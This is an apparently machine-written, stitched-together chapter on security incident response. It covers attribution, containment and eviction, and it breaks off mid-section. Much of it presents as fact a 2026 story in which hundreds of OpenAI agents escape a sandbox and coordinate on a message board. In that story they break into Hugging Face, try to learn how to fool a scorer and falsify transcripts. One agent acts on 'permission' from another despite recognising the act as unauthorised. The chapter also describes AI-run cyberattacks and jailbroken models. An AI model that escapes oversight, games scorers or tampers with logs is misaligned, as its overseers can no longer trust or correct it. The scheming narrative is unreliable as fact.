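Many exercises fail only afterwards, because nobody has to fix the problems they revealed. Exercise Cygnus is an example, and a better red team would not have helped. An organisation with many unresolved findings should probably fix those before paying for another exercise.

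### Cost, repetition and imagination

When free play is expensive, most of the cost comes from the exercise's scale and its use of live systems, not from the opponent's freedom. A live test occupies specialists for months, and in a large exercise an early win by the red team can leave thousands of people with nothing to do. Adding a few people to play the opponent in a two-hour discussion costs little, although the facilitator then has to improvise.

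Free play is also hard to repeat, because both sides make different choices each time. Suppose a red team would find a certain weakness in 30% of games. A single game has a 70% chance of missing it, and there is a 17% chance that five independent games would all miss it. One game in which the red team finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a plan is safe. Proving that a weakness exists takes less repetition, since one successful red-team call to a help desk shows that the procedure can fail. To compare two plans or measure improvement over time, organisers can use a scripted drill or repeat a recorded attack. *On Free-Form Gaming* (Jones, 1985) adds that free-form games cannot reproduce all the staff work of a real crisis and rarely cover one from beginning to end.

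A red team can test only the attacks it thinks of. If its members trained with the defenders, they may share their blind spots. Bringing in outsiders, using intelligence about real attackers and changing the team each year all help, but defenders still cannot prove that the list of attacks is complete.

A security team could use an AI agent as a red team hundreds of times, and the agent may try things that the staff would not. But agents may also act against real people and organisations, as AISI's hacking exercise showed. The team therefore needs to run the agent on a copy of its systems with no outside connection, and to have someone who can stop the run. The copy leaves out real suppliers, customers and help desks, so people still have to test those.

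## Deciding whether an incident is accident, misuse or adversary

Unlike the organisers of an exercise, responders to a real incident have to work out who is attacking, usually while they are repairing the damage. Attribution means finding out who or what caused an incident, and with what intent. It can take weeks, and the diagnosis may change several times. This happened after OpenAI's models attacked the hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026.

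### From odd behaviour to a security incident

OpenAI was running the models as agents in research systems that it had designed to keep most of them off the internet and apart from one another. In May, some agents in training began leaving notes for each other in a shared service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, in one of the first notes, an agent that could not reach a file it needed asked others to upload it if they found it. By 26 May, agents had also found an unauthorised way onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time, but the people who led incident response in early July did not know about the notes.

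On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They also saw that the agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff in effect treated the activity as a noisy experiment, and advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

Late on 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it became unavailable. This could have been an ordinary outage, but on 5 July responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone or something had taken administrator-level control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness they had found. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

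The responders had correctly identified a weakness and fixed it, which would have been enough for a passive hazard. But OpenAI then restarted the test that had given the agents a reason to break out, and the agents looked for other weaknesses. Someone who knew about the events of May and June might have predicted this, but the people making the decisions did not know about those events.

### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI

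Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to the police. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, blamed an autonomous AI agent system running on an unknown model. The model might have been a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an unrestricted open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. Both explanations assumed that somebody had chosen to attack. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the case as a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations, and attributed it to an attacker whom the company had not publicly identified.

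OpenAI at first thought it might be a victim. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alarm went off in OpenAI's own research systems, and nothing about it suggested a link with Hugging Face.

The link emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They told Hugging Face to replace the credentials, two of which it had already replaced during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators also found OpenAI's server name and the same outside account. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

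Attribution therefore took nine days from the first break-in and depended on two companies comparing records. Outsiders may have to wait longer if the developer, who has the most useful logs, does not come forward. In September, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published strong circumstantial evidence.

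### Investigating with AI

Hugging Face used AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. This let its investigators reconstruct the sequence of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of days.

The investigators first tried leading commercial models. They had to submit many real attack commands, which the providers' safety filters blocked because the filters could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

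Keeping the evidence in-house also avoids revealing it to the developer of the model behind the attack. Hugging Face did not name the commercial providers it had tried, but a company in its position could easily send its evidence to that developer. This might speed up attribution if the developer cooperated, but a developer with something to hide would learn what the investigators knew.

Many small organisations lack the hardware to run a large model. They could instead arrange vetted access to a commercial model, the kind OpenAI gave Hugging Face after the attack. The vetting has to happen before an emergency, because providers cannot switch off the filters for anyone who claims to be investigating a break-in when attackers would claim that too.

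### Which label fits

The fullest account of what the agents were doing came on 26 August, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

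In July, OpenAI thought that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reached the same conclusion. But METR's investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked and how to fool it. Within hours of meeting on the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, and they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the agents' efforts brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

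There are good reasons to call this an accident. Nobody ordered the attack, and OpenAI had tried to prevent the agents from reaching the internet. The test may also have included impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its public models have, and its training had rewarded similar shortcuts. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that some critics therefore found the outcome unsurprising. However, this incident resumed by a new route after someone fixed the cause, which most accidents do not do.

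Misuse fits less well, because it requires a person who directs the AI to do harm. OpenAI told the agents to attack software, but only the targets in the test. Schneier asks how the incident differs from the Morris worm, a program that Robert Morris, a student, released onto the internet in 1988 as an experiment and that spread much further than he intended. One difference is that Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers. OpenAI may have been careless, and a court might still hold it liable, but that would not make the incident misuse in this sense.

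By the four tests in the first section, the agents behaved like a strategic adversary. They changed their methods after OpenAI's repairs, prepared for a check they expected, tried to disguise what they had done and shared lessons from failed attempts. METR's investigators found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. However, the agents were not trying to do damage. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test. They also did not all act together. Some got in each other's way, others declined to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

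During the incident, "adversary" was the most useful label for responders because it would have led them to expect another attempt. To prevent a repeat, it is more useful to treat the case as an accident and examine the impossible tasks, the missing safeguards and the warnings that did not reach the right people. Responders did not need to know the motive to shut the agents out. This mattered because the first explanation stood for five weeks before METR's investigators corrected it.

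How an incident is labelled can also depend on who is involved. Schneier suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis, although the technical evidence might have been identical. The developer also has an interest in the label. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that investors read OpenAI's stories about dangerous models as stories about powerful ones. METR's investigation is a partial check on OpenAI's account. METR confirmed that the agents coordinated and knew they were exceeding their tasks, but OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered and could remove confidential information.

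### The American agencies' definition

In October 2026, three US agencies published ten practices for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls them the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on test environments, though they are voluntary. (The agencies write "super intelligence", which the US government adopted in September as its term for all AI. The ordinary word "AI" means the same thing.)

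NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an AI control incident much as the first section did, as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that breach the operator's limits. It adds that an action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it.

An outsider might hide instructions in a web page that an agent reads, or build a secret trigger into a model. If the agent then does what the outsider wanted, the agencies count the action as instructed, so they do not treat it as the main cause of a control incident.

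This definition settles several arguments about July 2026. To call something a control incident, investigators do not have to prove malice or decide whether an agent understood what it was doing, even though *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) uses the word "rogue". They only have to establish that nobody directed the agent. No outsider has to suffer harm either, so the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own service in late June would also qualify. The agencies separately classify events that could foreseeably have led to a control incident as near-misses.

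The definition also explains why the two companies could describe the same events differently. A control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or its data. OpenAI had a control incident that caused a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. A control incident can also happen without hacking, for example if an agent makes unauthorised payments.

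But the definition is hard to apply on the first day. An agent following hidden instructions may behave exactly like one that has exceeded its task on its own. To tell them apart, investigators have to check everything the agent read, and failing to find planted text does not prove there was none. They may have to respond long before they know whether the event meets the definition.

Instructions from other agents also make incidents hard to classify. One of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised this was unauthorised. Another agent then posted permission on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. If the agent that gave permission counts as an adversarial source, the first agent's action was "instructed", even though no human was involved. Investigators can avoid this odd result by treating all the agents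 as one group, which the words "one or more" allow. This would be harder if the agents belonged to different companies and each company blamed the other's agents.

An incident can also have mixed causes. Suppose a criminal plants an instruction to copy one file, and the agent breaks into three other systems to get it. The criminal directed the copying, but arguably not the break-ins. The definition does not specify how much freedom an instruction can leave the agent before the agent's choices count as its own. It also does not define "significant". The agencies advise organisations to set their own criteria for severity, so two companies could classify the notes of May 2026 differently.

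NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, lists evidence collection and the division of responsibility among those who develop, deploy and use AI models as subjects for future work.

### A poisoning that looked natural and a blackout that looked like an attack

In September and October 1984, 751 people in and around The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, fell ill with salmonella after eating at local restaurants. Most had eaten from salad bars. Health investigators considered sabotage but concluded that restaurant workers had probably contaminated the food by accident, because many workers were also ill, nobody had claimed responsibility, and there was no obvious motive.

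In fact, members of a religious commune had put the bacteria in the salad bars. They were in a dispute with the county and wanted to see whether they could make enough voters ill to influence the November election. The truth came out a year later, when the commune's leader publicly accused some of his former aides. Police then found the same strain of salmonella in the commune's laboratory.

The evidence for an accident was weaker than it looked. Restaurant workers also ate from the salad bars, so they would have fallen ill whether the contamination was accidental or deliberate. The absence of any claim of responsibility was also uninformative, because poisoners who might want to repeat the attack in November had good reason to say nothing.

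People also commonly mistake accidents for attacks. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. Less than two years after the attacks of September 2001, many feared terrorism. A computer worm had been spreading for several days, which made a cyberattack seem plausible, and a statement attributed to al-Qaeda soon claimed responsibility. A joint American and Canadian task force found no evidence of an attack. Power lines in Ohio had sagged into overgrown trees, and a software fault had disabled the control room's alarms.

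A claim of responsibility, or the lack of one, should count for little in deciding whether an incident was an attack, because people can easily make or withhold claims. Nobody claimed responsibility for the real attack in Oregon, and the attack that somebody claimed in 2003 had not happened. Matching bacteria in Oregon and damaged power lines in 2003 were harder to fake, and this evidence settled the two cases.

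### Restoring or holding

Responders often have to choose before they have such evidence. Suppose a company's payment system stops working. The staff can restore it at once or keep it offline while they search for an intruder. The table gives invented costs for each choice.

| Choice | Cost if it was an accident | Cost if it was an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Restore at once | 1 | 50 |
| Hold and search | 10 | 12 |

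If $p$ is the probability of an attack, restoring has an expected cost of $1 + 49p$ and holding has an expected cost of $10 + 2p$. Holding is better when

$$1 + 49p > 10 + 2p, \quad\text{so}\quad p > \frac{9}{47} \approx 19\%.$$

Given these consequences, the staff should hold even if an accident is three times as likely as an attack.

Suppose they start with a 30% probability of an attack. Holding then has an expected cost of 10.6, compared with 15.7 for restoring. Next they discover that a routine software update ran just before the failure. Experience suggests that this is true of 80% of accidents, because updates cause many of them, but of only 20% of attacks. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an attack falls to

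$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.8} \approx 10\%,$$

which is below the threshold, so they should restore the system.

An attacker who knows how the staff reason can wait for an update before striking. If 80% of attacks follow an update, the same share as for accidents, discovering an update does not change the probability of an attack. It remains 30%, and the staff should hold. Even a less exact imitation of accidents is enough, because the probability of an attack after an update rises back above 19% once about 44% of attacks follow one.

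Once attackers fake a sign, trusting it is worse than ignoring it. If the staff restore after an update and hold otherwise, the expected loss is about 7.8 when attackers do not time their attacks to follow updates and about 14.7 when they do, compared with 10.6 for always holding. Checking several signs helps only if they are hard to fake together, because an attacker who has studied the company's checklist could fake three easy signs as readily as one.

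Responders can therefore ask how hard it would be for an opponent to produce each sign. An opponent can easily choose when to attack, but would find it much harder to make the same stolen credentials and the same outside account appear in the records of two companies investigating separately, as they did on 20 July. Even this kind of match is better evidence of which systems were involved than of who controlled them, because an intruder could have been using OpenAI's servers.

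The 30% starting figure also needs checking. A company could calculate it from past incidents, but its records will include some that were misclassified. A list of outbreaks compiled before the commune's leader spoke out would have counted the one in Oregon as natural. As in the earlier air marshal example, the staff can ask whether their estimate is clearly above or below 19%, and look for better evidence if it is close.

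More evidence cannot help investigators if the right explanation is not among those they are considering. Hugging Face published two possible explanations, and neither was that an AI company had lost control of its own test. On 17 July, OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim. An organisation that runs AI agents should consider from the start that its own agents may have caused the incident, and keep some probability for causes nobody has thought of.

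### What to do before the cause is known

Some actions make sense almost regardless of an incident's cause. During the Oregon outbreak, restaurants closed their salad bars while investigators still believed the outbreak was an accident. This protected customers from both careless workers and poisoners. Hugging Face replaced its stolen credentials before it knew who had taken them. This made the stolen credentials useless to the attacker and later helped to identify OpenAI's agents.

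Pausing an experiment usually does less harm than pausing a public service. Suppose pausing an AI test does 1 unit of harm if the alarm is false and prevents a net 40 units if it is real. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real problem is above $1/41$, or about 2.4%. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. For the most severe alarms, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a better default, but it will work only if false alarms are rare enough that staff don't start dismissing alarms out of habit.

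Responders should also contact any outside organisation whose systems or accounts appear in their logs. The US agencies recommend giving outsiders a way to report incidents to the right people. Both sides need to confirm each other's identity, since an intruder could pose as a victim to learn how the investigation is going. Responders can give practical help to those affected, such as telling customers to replace their passwords, before they know the motive. Isolating systems is also often sensible, but an opponent who is watching may react, so the order of the steps matters.

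Repairs can destroy evidence. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board when it rebuilt the shared service in July, but its responders had preserved the old storage first. The table lists other material worth saving.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | How it can be lost or mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Logs stored where the suspect system cannot alter them | What happened, and in what order | Automatic deletion after a few weeks |
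| A copy of the affected storage | What an intruder or agent left behind | Rebuilding the system erases it |
| The agent's instructions, settings and permissions | Whether the operator directed the action | Staff change them during the response |
| Everything the agent read, including web pages and messages | Whether someone planted instructions | Pages change or disappear |
| The agent's written reasoning | What it was trying to do | It may be incomplete |
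| The exact version of the model | Whether it does the same thing again under the same conditions | The developer deletes it or locks it away |
| Alarms that staff dismissed, and their reasons | When they could first have responded | People may not want to record a mistake |

Logs need protection because agents may tamper with them. METR's investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, and could not rule out larger changes they had missed. The agents seem to have been trying to fool the automatic scorer, not human investigators, but the false entries could mislead both. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its scoring and monitoring systems use, though the two accounts may refer to different records. An investigator with an independent copy, such as a network log from another machine, does not have to decide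 which account applies.

Some evidence never reaches outsiders. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report left out the agents' exact prompt, which is central to deciding what they were instructed to do. METR's investigators also could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away. That was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented them from repeating the events under controlled conditions, which is almost never possible with human attackers. A developer could let a few investigators use such a model on an isolated system, though this would require extra staff and security.

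Saved evidence can be dangerous if agents can reach it. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found digital keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the shared service, and used them to regain administrator access. Responders should store their copies of evidence where no agent can reach them, and cancel every key the copies contain.

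## Containing an opponent who watches the response

Once responders have saved their evidence, they have to stop the incident from spreading, which they can often do before removing its cause. But when a security team disables a stolen account, the intruder learns that someone is looking, and often how much they have found.

### Acting now or waiting

American officials quoted by TechTarget warn that an intruder who notices the response may hide or do more damage, for instance by setting off ransomware. But while the team waits, the intruder keeps stealing. The FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory with other agencies, adds that a response on one network may lead intruders to hide their access to others, so a company that acts too soon can spoil another's investigation. The hackers it describes, like Scattered Spider, watched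 for signs that they had been detected, often by breaking into mail servers or administrators' accounts.

How long to wait depends mostly on how fast the damage grows. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the team has not yet found all the intruder's ways in, and that this chance halves with every three days of quiet observation. An incomplete removal costs 60, and the intruder does $d$ of damage a day. If the team acts after $t$ days, the expected cost is

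$$dt + 60 \times 0.8 \times 2^{-t/3}.$$

The best time to act is after about a week when the damage is 2 a day, and after about four days when it is 4 a day. Above 11 a day, the team should act immediately, even though it will probably miss something. A spy who copies a few documents a week may be worth watching, but ransomware that is about to lock a hospital's files is not. The formula also overstates the value of waiting, because it assumes that the team keeps finding more as it watches.

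### Removing an intruder in one operation

In 2021 Russia's foreign intelligence service turned out to have entered several US government networks through software from the company SolarWinds. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* told agencies how to get the intruders out. Together with CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), it gives roughly this sequence:

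1. Observe quietly. The team copies logs and other evidence before changing anything, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020) and its partners in four other countries also advise. It contacts users by phone, as in a ransomware attack, and keeps samples of the intruder's software off public analysis sites.
2. Map the footholds. The team lists every account, machine and outside connection that the intruder could have used. If it cannot show that the activity on an affected server's accounts was innocent, it assumes that the intruder controls the most powerful of them.
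3. Prepare. Managers work out which services will stop and agree to the disruption, and the team makes sure that machines needing updates will be switched on.
4. Close everything together. The agency disconnects from the internet, for three to five days by CISA's estimate. The team then removes malicious software, rebuilds machines and changes passwords in a fixed order. For example, it has to reset the account that vouches for every login twice, and the second reset must wait until the first has finished.
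5. Watch for a return. Senior managers receive an assessment of the remaining risk before they decide to reconnect. Monitoring continues for weeks, because intruders often keep several ways back in and these ones had shown "extreme patience".

An agency that can identify every compromised machine with certainty may disconnect only those. Identifying them is difficult when an intruder uses stolen passwords, because the activity looks like an employee's.

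CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announced software that builds an eviction plan by matching countermeasures to the methods an intruder has used. An intruder can study the tool too, but cannot work out which day the defenders have chosen just from knowing that they usually close every route at once.

### The second intruder at the personnel office

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps federal employees' files, including background checks for security clearances. Krebs on Security (2016), citing a congressional report, recounts that OPM learned on 20 March 2014 that someone was taking data from its network. With help from other agencies, OPM watched the intruder for two months.

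The intruder then installed keystroke-recording software on several database administrators' computers. In CBS News' *Report slams government agency for missed opportunities before hack*, Jeff Wagner, who ran the office's security operations, says the danger of acting too early had passed and "now the risk was becoming having them in too long". In late May, in an operation they called the "Big Bang", staff reset administrators' accounts, gave affected users new ones and took compromised systems offline.

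The office missed a second intruder, who had logged in on 7 May with a contractor's credentials and created another way in. In July and August, this intruder took background files covering more than 21.5 million people. The intruder then took 4.2 million personnel records in December and began taking fingerprints the following March. The office found the first signs of this intrusion on 15 April 2015, almost 11 months after the Big Bang.

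The removal failed because the office did not know about a second intruder, and watching the first closely may have made the second easier to miss. The case does not show that the office should have acted sooner, because the second intruder arrived seven weeks into the observation, using credentials that expelling the first would not necessarily have cancelled. Requiring a second proof of identity at login, which had long been mandatory under federal rules, would have helped more. The investigators concluded that this would have ended the intruder's access, and it would have worked without anyone knowing about the second intruder.

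The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) describes the two breaches at the Office of Personnel Management as likely connected and possibly coordinated. If they were coordinated, the second intruder may have been a reserve in case the office discovered the first. The office's director disputed much of the report, and the committee's leading Democrat refused to support it, partly because of how it treated contractors' role.

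### How quickly countermeasures wear off

Even complete removal may only lead the opponent to look for a new method. Two wartime contests give some idea of how quickly this happens.

In Iraq in 2003, insurgents set off many roadside bombs by radio, using devices such as car-alarm remotes and mobile phones. American forces fitted their vehicles with jammers. The insurgents changed frequencies, then relied increasingly on wires, pressure plates and infrared sensors, which radio jammers could not block. By 2007, American commanders estimated that it took about six bombs to cause one casualty, up from about one early in the war. But the insurgents were planting far more bombs, and American deaths from them kept rising until 2007.

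Deaths fell sharply in 2008. Jammers were only one of many possible reasons, along with better armoured vehicles, extra troops and Sunni groups that had changed sides. Still, forcing the insurgents to change methods had some value, because a bomber who uses a wire has to wait at the other end of it, where soldiers may find him. But the jammers also interfered with the soldiers' own radios.

By spring 1942, British scientists knew that strips of metal foil dropped from aircraft, codenamed "Window", would fill German radar screens with false echoes. Commanders held it back for more than a year because they feared Germany would copy it and bomb Britain under the same cover. German engineers had already tested the same idea, and their leaders were holding it back for the same reason.

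The British first used Window over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. They had been losing about 6% of their bombers in raids on the city.

| Raid on Hamburg, 1943 | Bombers sent | Bombers lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–25 July | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| 27–28 July | 787 | 17 | 2.2% |
| 29–30 July | 777 | 28 | 3.6% |
| 2–3 August | 740 | 30 | 4.1% |

The British lost part of the advantage within ten days, although a violent storm contributed to their losses in the last raid. German fighter crews began to hunt by eye, helped by searchlights and fires, and later received a radar on a wavelength that the foil did not disrupt. In March 1944, Britain lost 95 of the 795 bombers (12%) it sent to Nuremberg, though moonlight also helped the fighters that night.

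The delay was partly justified. By mid-1943 Britain had radar that foil affected less, and Germany had fewer bombers to send, so imitation had become less dangerous. But Germany already had the idea, so the secrecy protected little, and Window might have saved crews who died during the delay.

A security team that learns to recognise an intruder's tools faces a similar choice, since blocking them shows the intruder that the team can recognise them. CISA's playbooks suggest that the advantage will last longest if the team can recognise the intruder's methods. These are harder to change than internet addresses, a list of which soon goes out of date, but they are also harder to detect.

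### Circuit breakers and escalation

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a containment plan for AI systems that people no longer control and could regain control of only at extreme cost. It divides loss-of-control incidents into accidental and adversarial ones.

In an accidental incident, systems interact too fast or depend on one another too closely. Gruetzemacher would use circuit breakers, automatic halts that people set up in advance and can reset quickly, like those that shut down a nuclear reactor. A damaged breaker should still disconnect the system. In an adversarial incident, an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Officials would then authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. The table summarises both responses at three levels of severity.

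| Severity | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: escalating measures |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no major restrictions on infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, sealed environments, steps that need human approval | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using AI against the threat |
| Class 1: major restrictions | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, controls on computing power | Shutting networks, cutting off computing power, joint action by several countries |
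| Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns across several countries | Cutting electricity and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

Gruetzemacher thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, where a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe. He also wants countries to prepare food, medicine and power supplies for a shutdown, partly so that leaders would be willing to order one. Lifting the restrictions before removing the threat would bring back the original danger, because an adversarial system might have left dormant copies elsewhere.

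The plan depends on knowing which kind of incident it is, but Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how to tell the two kinds apart, and he leaves detection and verification for later work. He argues that a response should work even when detection is poor. That is plausible for stopping a system, which often makes sense whatever the cause, but much less plausible for restarting one. As with the failed payment system in the previous section, a mistake either way is harmful, and here a quick reset could give an adversary another chance.

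The categories also overlap. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began as an accident, but the agents behaved like adversaries. Gruetzemacher counts a slow loss of human skills and oversight as accidental, but that loss takes years, so a breaker that trips in seconds cannot stop it.

A planner could keep the useful part of the distinction by treating stopping and restarting as separate decisions. A breaker would stop the system automatically, before anyone knew the cause. Staff would then restart a small part of it in the restricted "safe mode" that Gruetzemacher suggests for diagnosis. If they found a faulty connection and could reproduce the failure, they could restart the rest. If the trouble returned by another route, they would halt everything and escalate. The delay would prolong the disruption from simple accidents, and an attacker could still trip the breaker on purpose, as with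 a trading halt.

Gruetzemacher's rule for choosing a class needs changing too. He suggests that a measure becomes justified when the incident has done about as much damage as the measure would. Suppose a shutdown would do 100 units of damage, and an incident has done 10 so far, with the total doubling every day. If officials wait until the incident has done more than 100, they will shut down after four days, when it has done 160, and the shutdown will bring the total to 260. Shutting down on the first day would have limited the total to 110. If the incident had already done 150 but was fading, a shutdown might only add to the damage. Officials should therefore compare the damage a shutdown would do with the damage it would prevent.

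### Intrusions run by AI

Officials may have less time for such comparisons when software carries out the attack. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimated that its model, Claude, did 80% to 90% of the tactical work while people supervised. The operators had to check Claude's claims because it exaggerated its results, reporting credentials that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries.

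A year later, people were doing less of the work in an attack. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported that the attackers' tools gave up stealth for speed and left obvious traces, but still succeeded without human help. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, described another agent built to carry out a whole attack without human intervention. The 44 agents in The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) show how cheaply an attacker can now add the equivalent of staff.

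Some of these attacks last long enough for defenders to respond. Mascellino (2026), in *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, reported that a DeepSeek model with its safeguards bypassed attacked a European telecoms company for two weeks. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans before accessing files*, reported that in September 2026 an autonomous agent scanned a Spanish firm for weaknesses and then reached its files. Investigators were still working on that case when the article appeared.

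Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a political activist, several criminals and a state spy who each ran campaigns against multiple victims. A year earlier, these campaigns would have needed many skilled people. CyberScoop noted that AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations in the report. Responders can therefore no longer assume that a sophisticated attack comes from a government, or that a lone criminal will soon run out of ideas.

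In a separate study of 832 accounts it had banned, Anthropic found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. The sample included only accounts that used Anthropic's models and had enough detail to analyse, so the study cannot show how common this is among attackers in general.

AI companies can close an attacker's account, but this often only delays the attacker. The activist in Anthropic's September report was using stolen access keys, and someone who loses one stolen key can look for another. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on private computers has no account to close. Agents may also look for a way round a block, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 after the company repaired its shared service. That case and AISI's hacking exercise are better evidence of how agents react than the criminal attacks are, because investigators had the agents' own records.

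### Home ground and decoys

Defenders still have some advantages. They own the network, so they can record what happens on it, rearrange it overnight and choose when to disconnect it. An AI intruder needs access to a model, computers to run it on and usually a connection between those computers and the target. Defenders can look for or cut each of these, though they may need help from other companies.

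Defenders can also plant decoys. CISA's playbooks mention fake accounts, fake data and whole decoy networks. Employees have no reason to use a fake account, so a login attempt on one is a strong sign of an intruder. Skilled teams can also divert an intruder into a copy of a system and study it there, which counts as containment as long as the copy is sealed.

Decoys work especially well against an attacker in a hurry. If 10 of a company's 100 accounts are fake and an intruder cannot tell which, trying five accounts carries a 42% chance of hitting at least one fake, and trying 20 carries a 90% chance. A noisy agent like those Google found would probably set off an alarm early. Its operators could slow it down, but that would make it less useful.

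Decoys will cause false alarms when a company's own AI agents enter them, unless the company limits where those agents can go. A capable intruder may also recognise that an account is fake if it has never sent an email. At OPM, defenders concentrated on the intruder they could see. An attacker could create this distraction deliberately by sending a loud agent in through one route and a quiet one through another.

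### Judging whether silence means defeat

After a removal, the team usually sees no sign of the intruder. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the intruder is still inside, and the team has a 10% chance each day of noticing an active intruder. The chance that an active intruder would have gone unnoticed for 30 days is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, so after 30 quiet days the chance that the intruder is still inside falls to about 2%.

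Now suppose that half of the intruders who survive a removal lie dormant. The chance that an intruder is still inside is 18% after 30 quiet days and still about 18% after a quiet year, because further silence rules out only the intruders who would have acted. If rebuilding the affected machines removes nine out of ten hidden footholds, it immediately cuts that chance to about 2%.

The 10% detection rate also needs testing. OPM's second intruder installed more malicious software nine days after the Big Bang, but the office saw nothing because its monitoring was poor. CISA suggests that advanced teams imitate the intruder's methods after an incident to check whether their new defences detect them. If the sensors miss the imitation, the team can conclude very little from a month without alerts.

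As with staged reopening, the team needs to have found and closed the way in. It should also have replaced every password and key the intruder could reach. Someone outside the team should check the work. US civilian agencies that use CISA's playbook, for example, cannot close a major incident until CISA has reviewed it. The team can also set an alert for any attempt to use a cancelled password. If someone tries one a month later, the intruder is probably still trying to return.

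With an AI agent, the team also has to account for every running copy, every scheduled task and any instructions left for later agents. The team can then run the same model in a sealed copy of the network to see whether it finds another way in. If it finds one, the team can close that gap, but finding none is only moderately reassuring because the model may recognise the test.

Sometimes investigators never find out how the intruder first got in. The team can then restore services in stages, starting with those where a second break-in would do the least harm, and rebuild the most sensitive systems from scratch. This is expensive, and managers will be tempted to stop after a few quiet weeks. That is easier to resist if they agree, before the team removes the intruder, on what evidence they will need to reconnect each system.

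## Warning the public when the attacker is listening

A security team can plan by phone how to remove an intruder and tell nobody outside. But customers or neighbours may need a warning before the team has finished, and a message that reaches a million people will probably reach the intruder too.

### Speaking early about passive hazards

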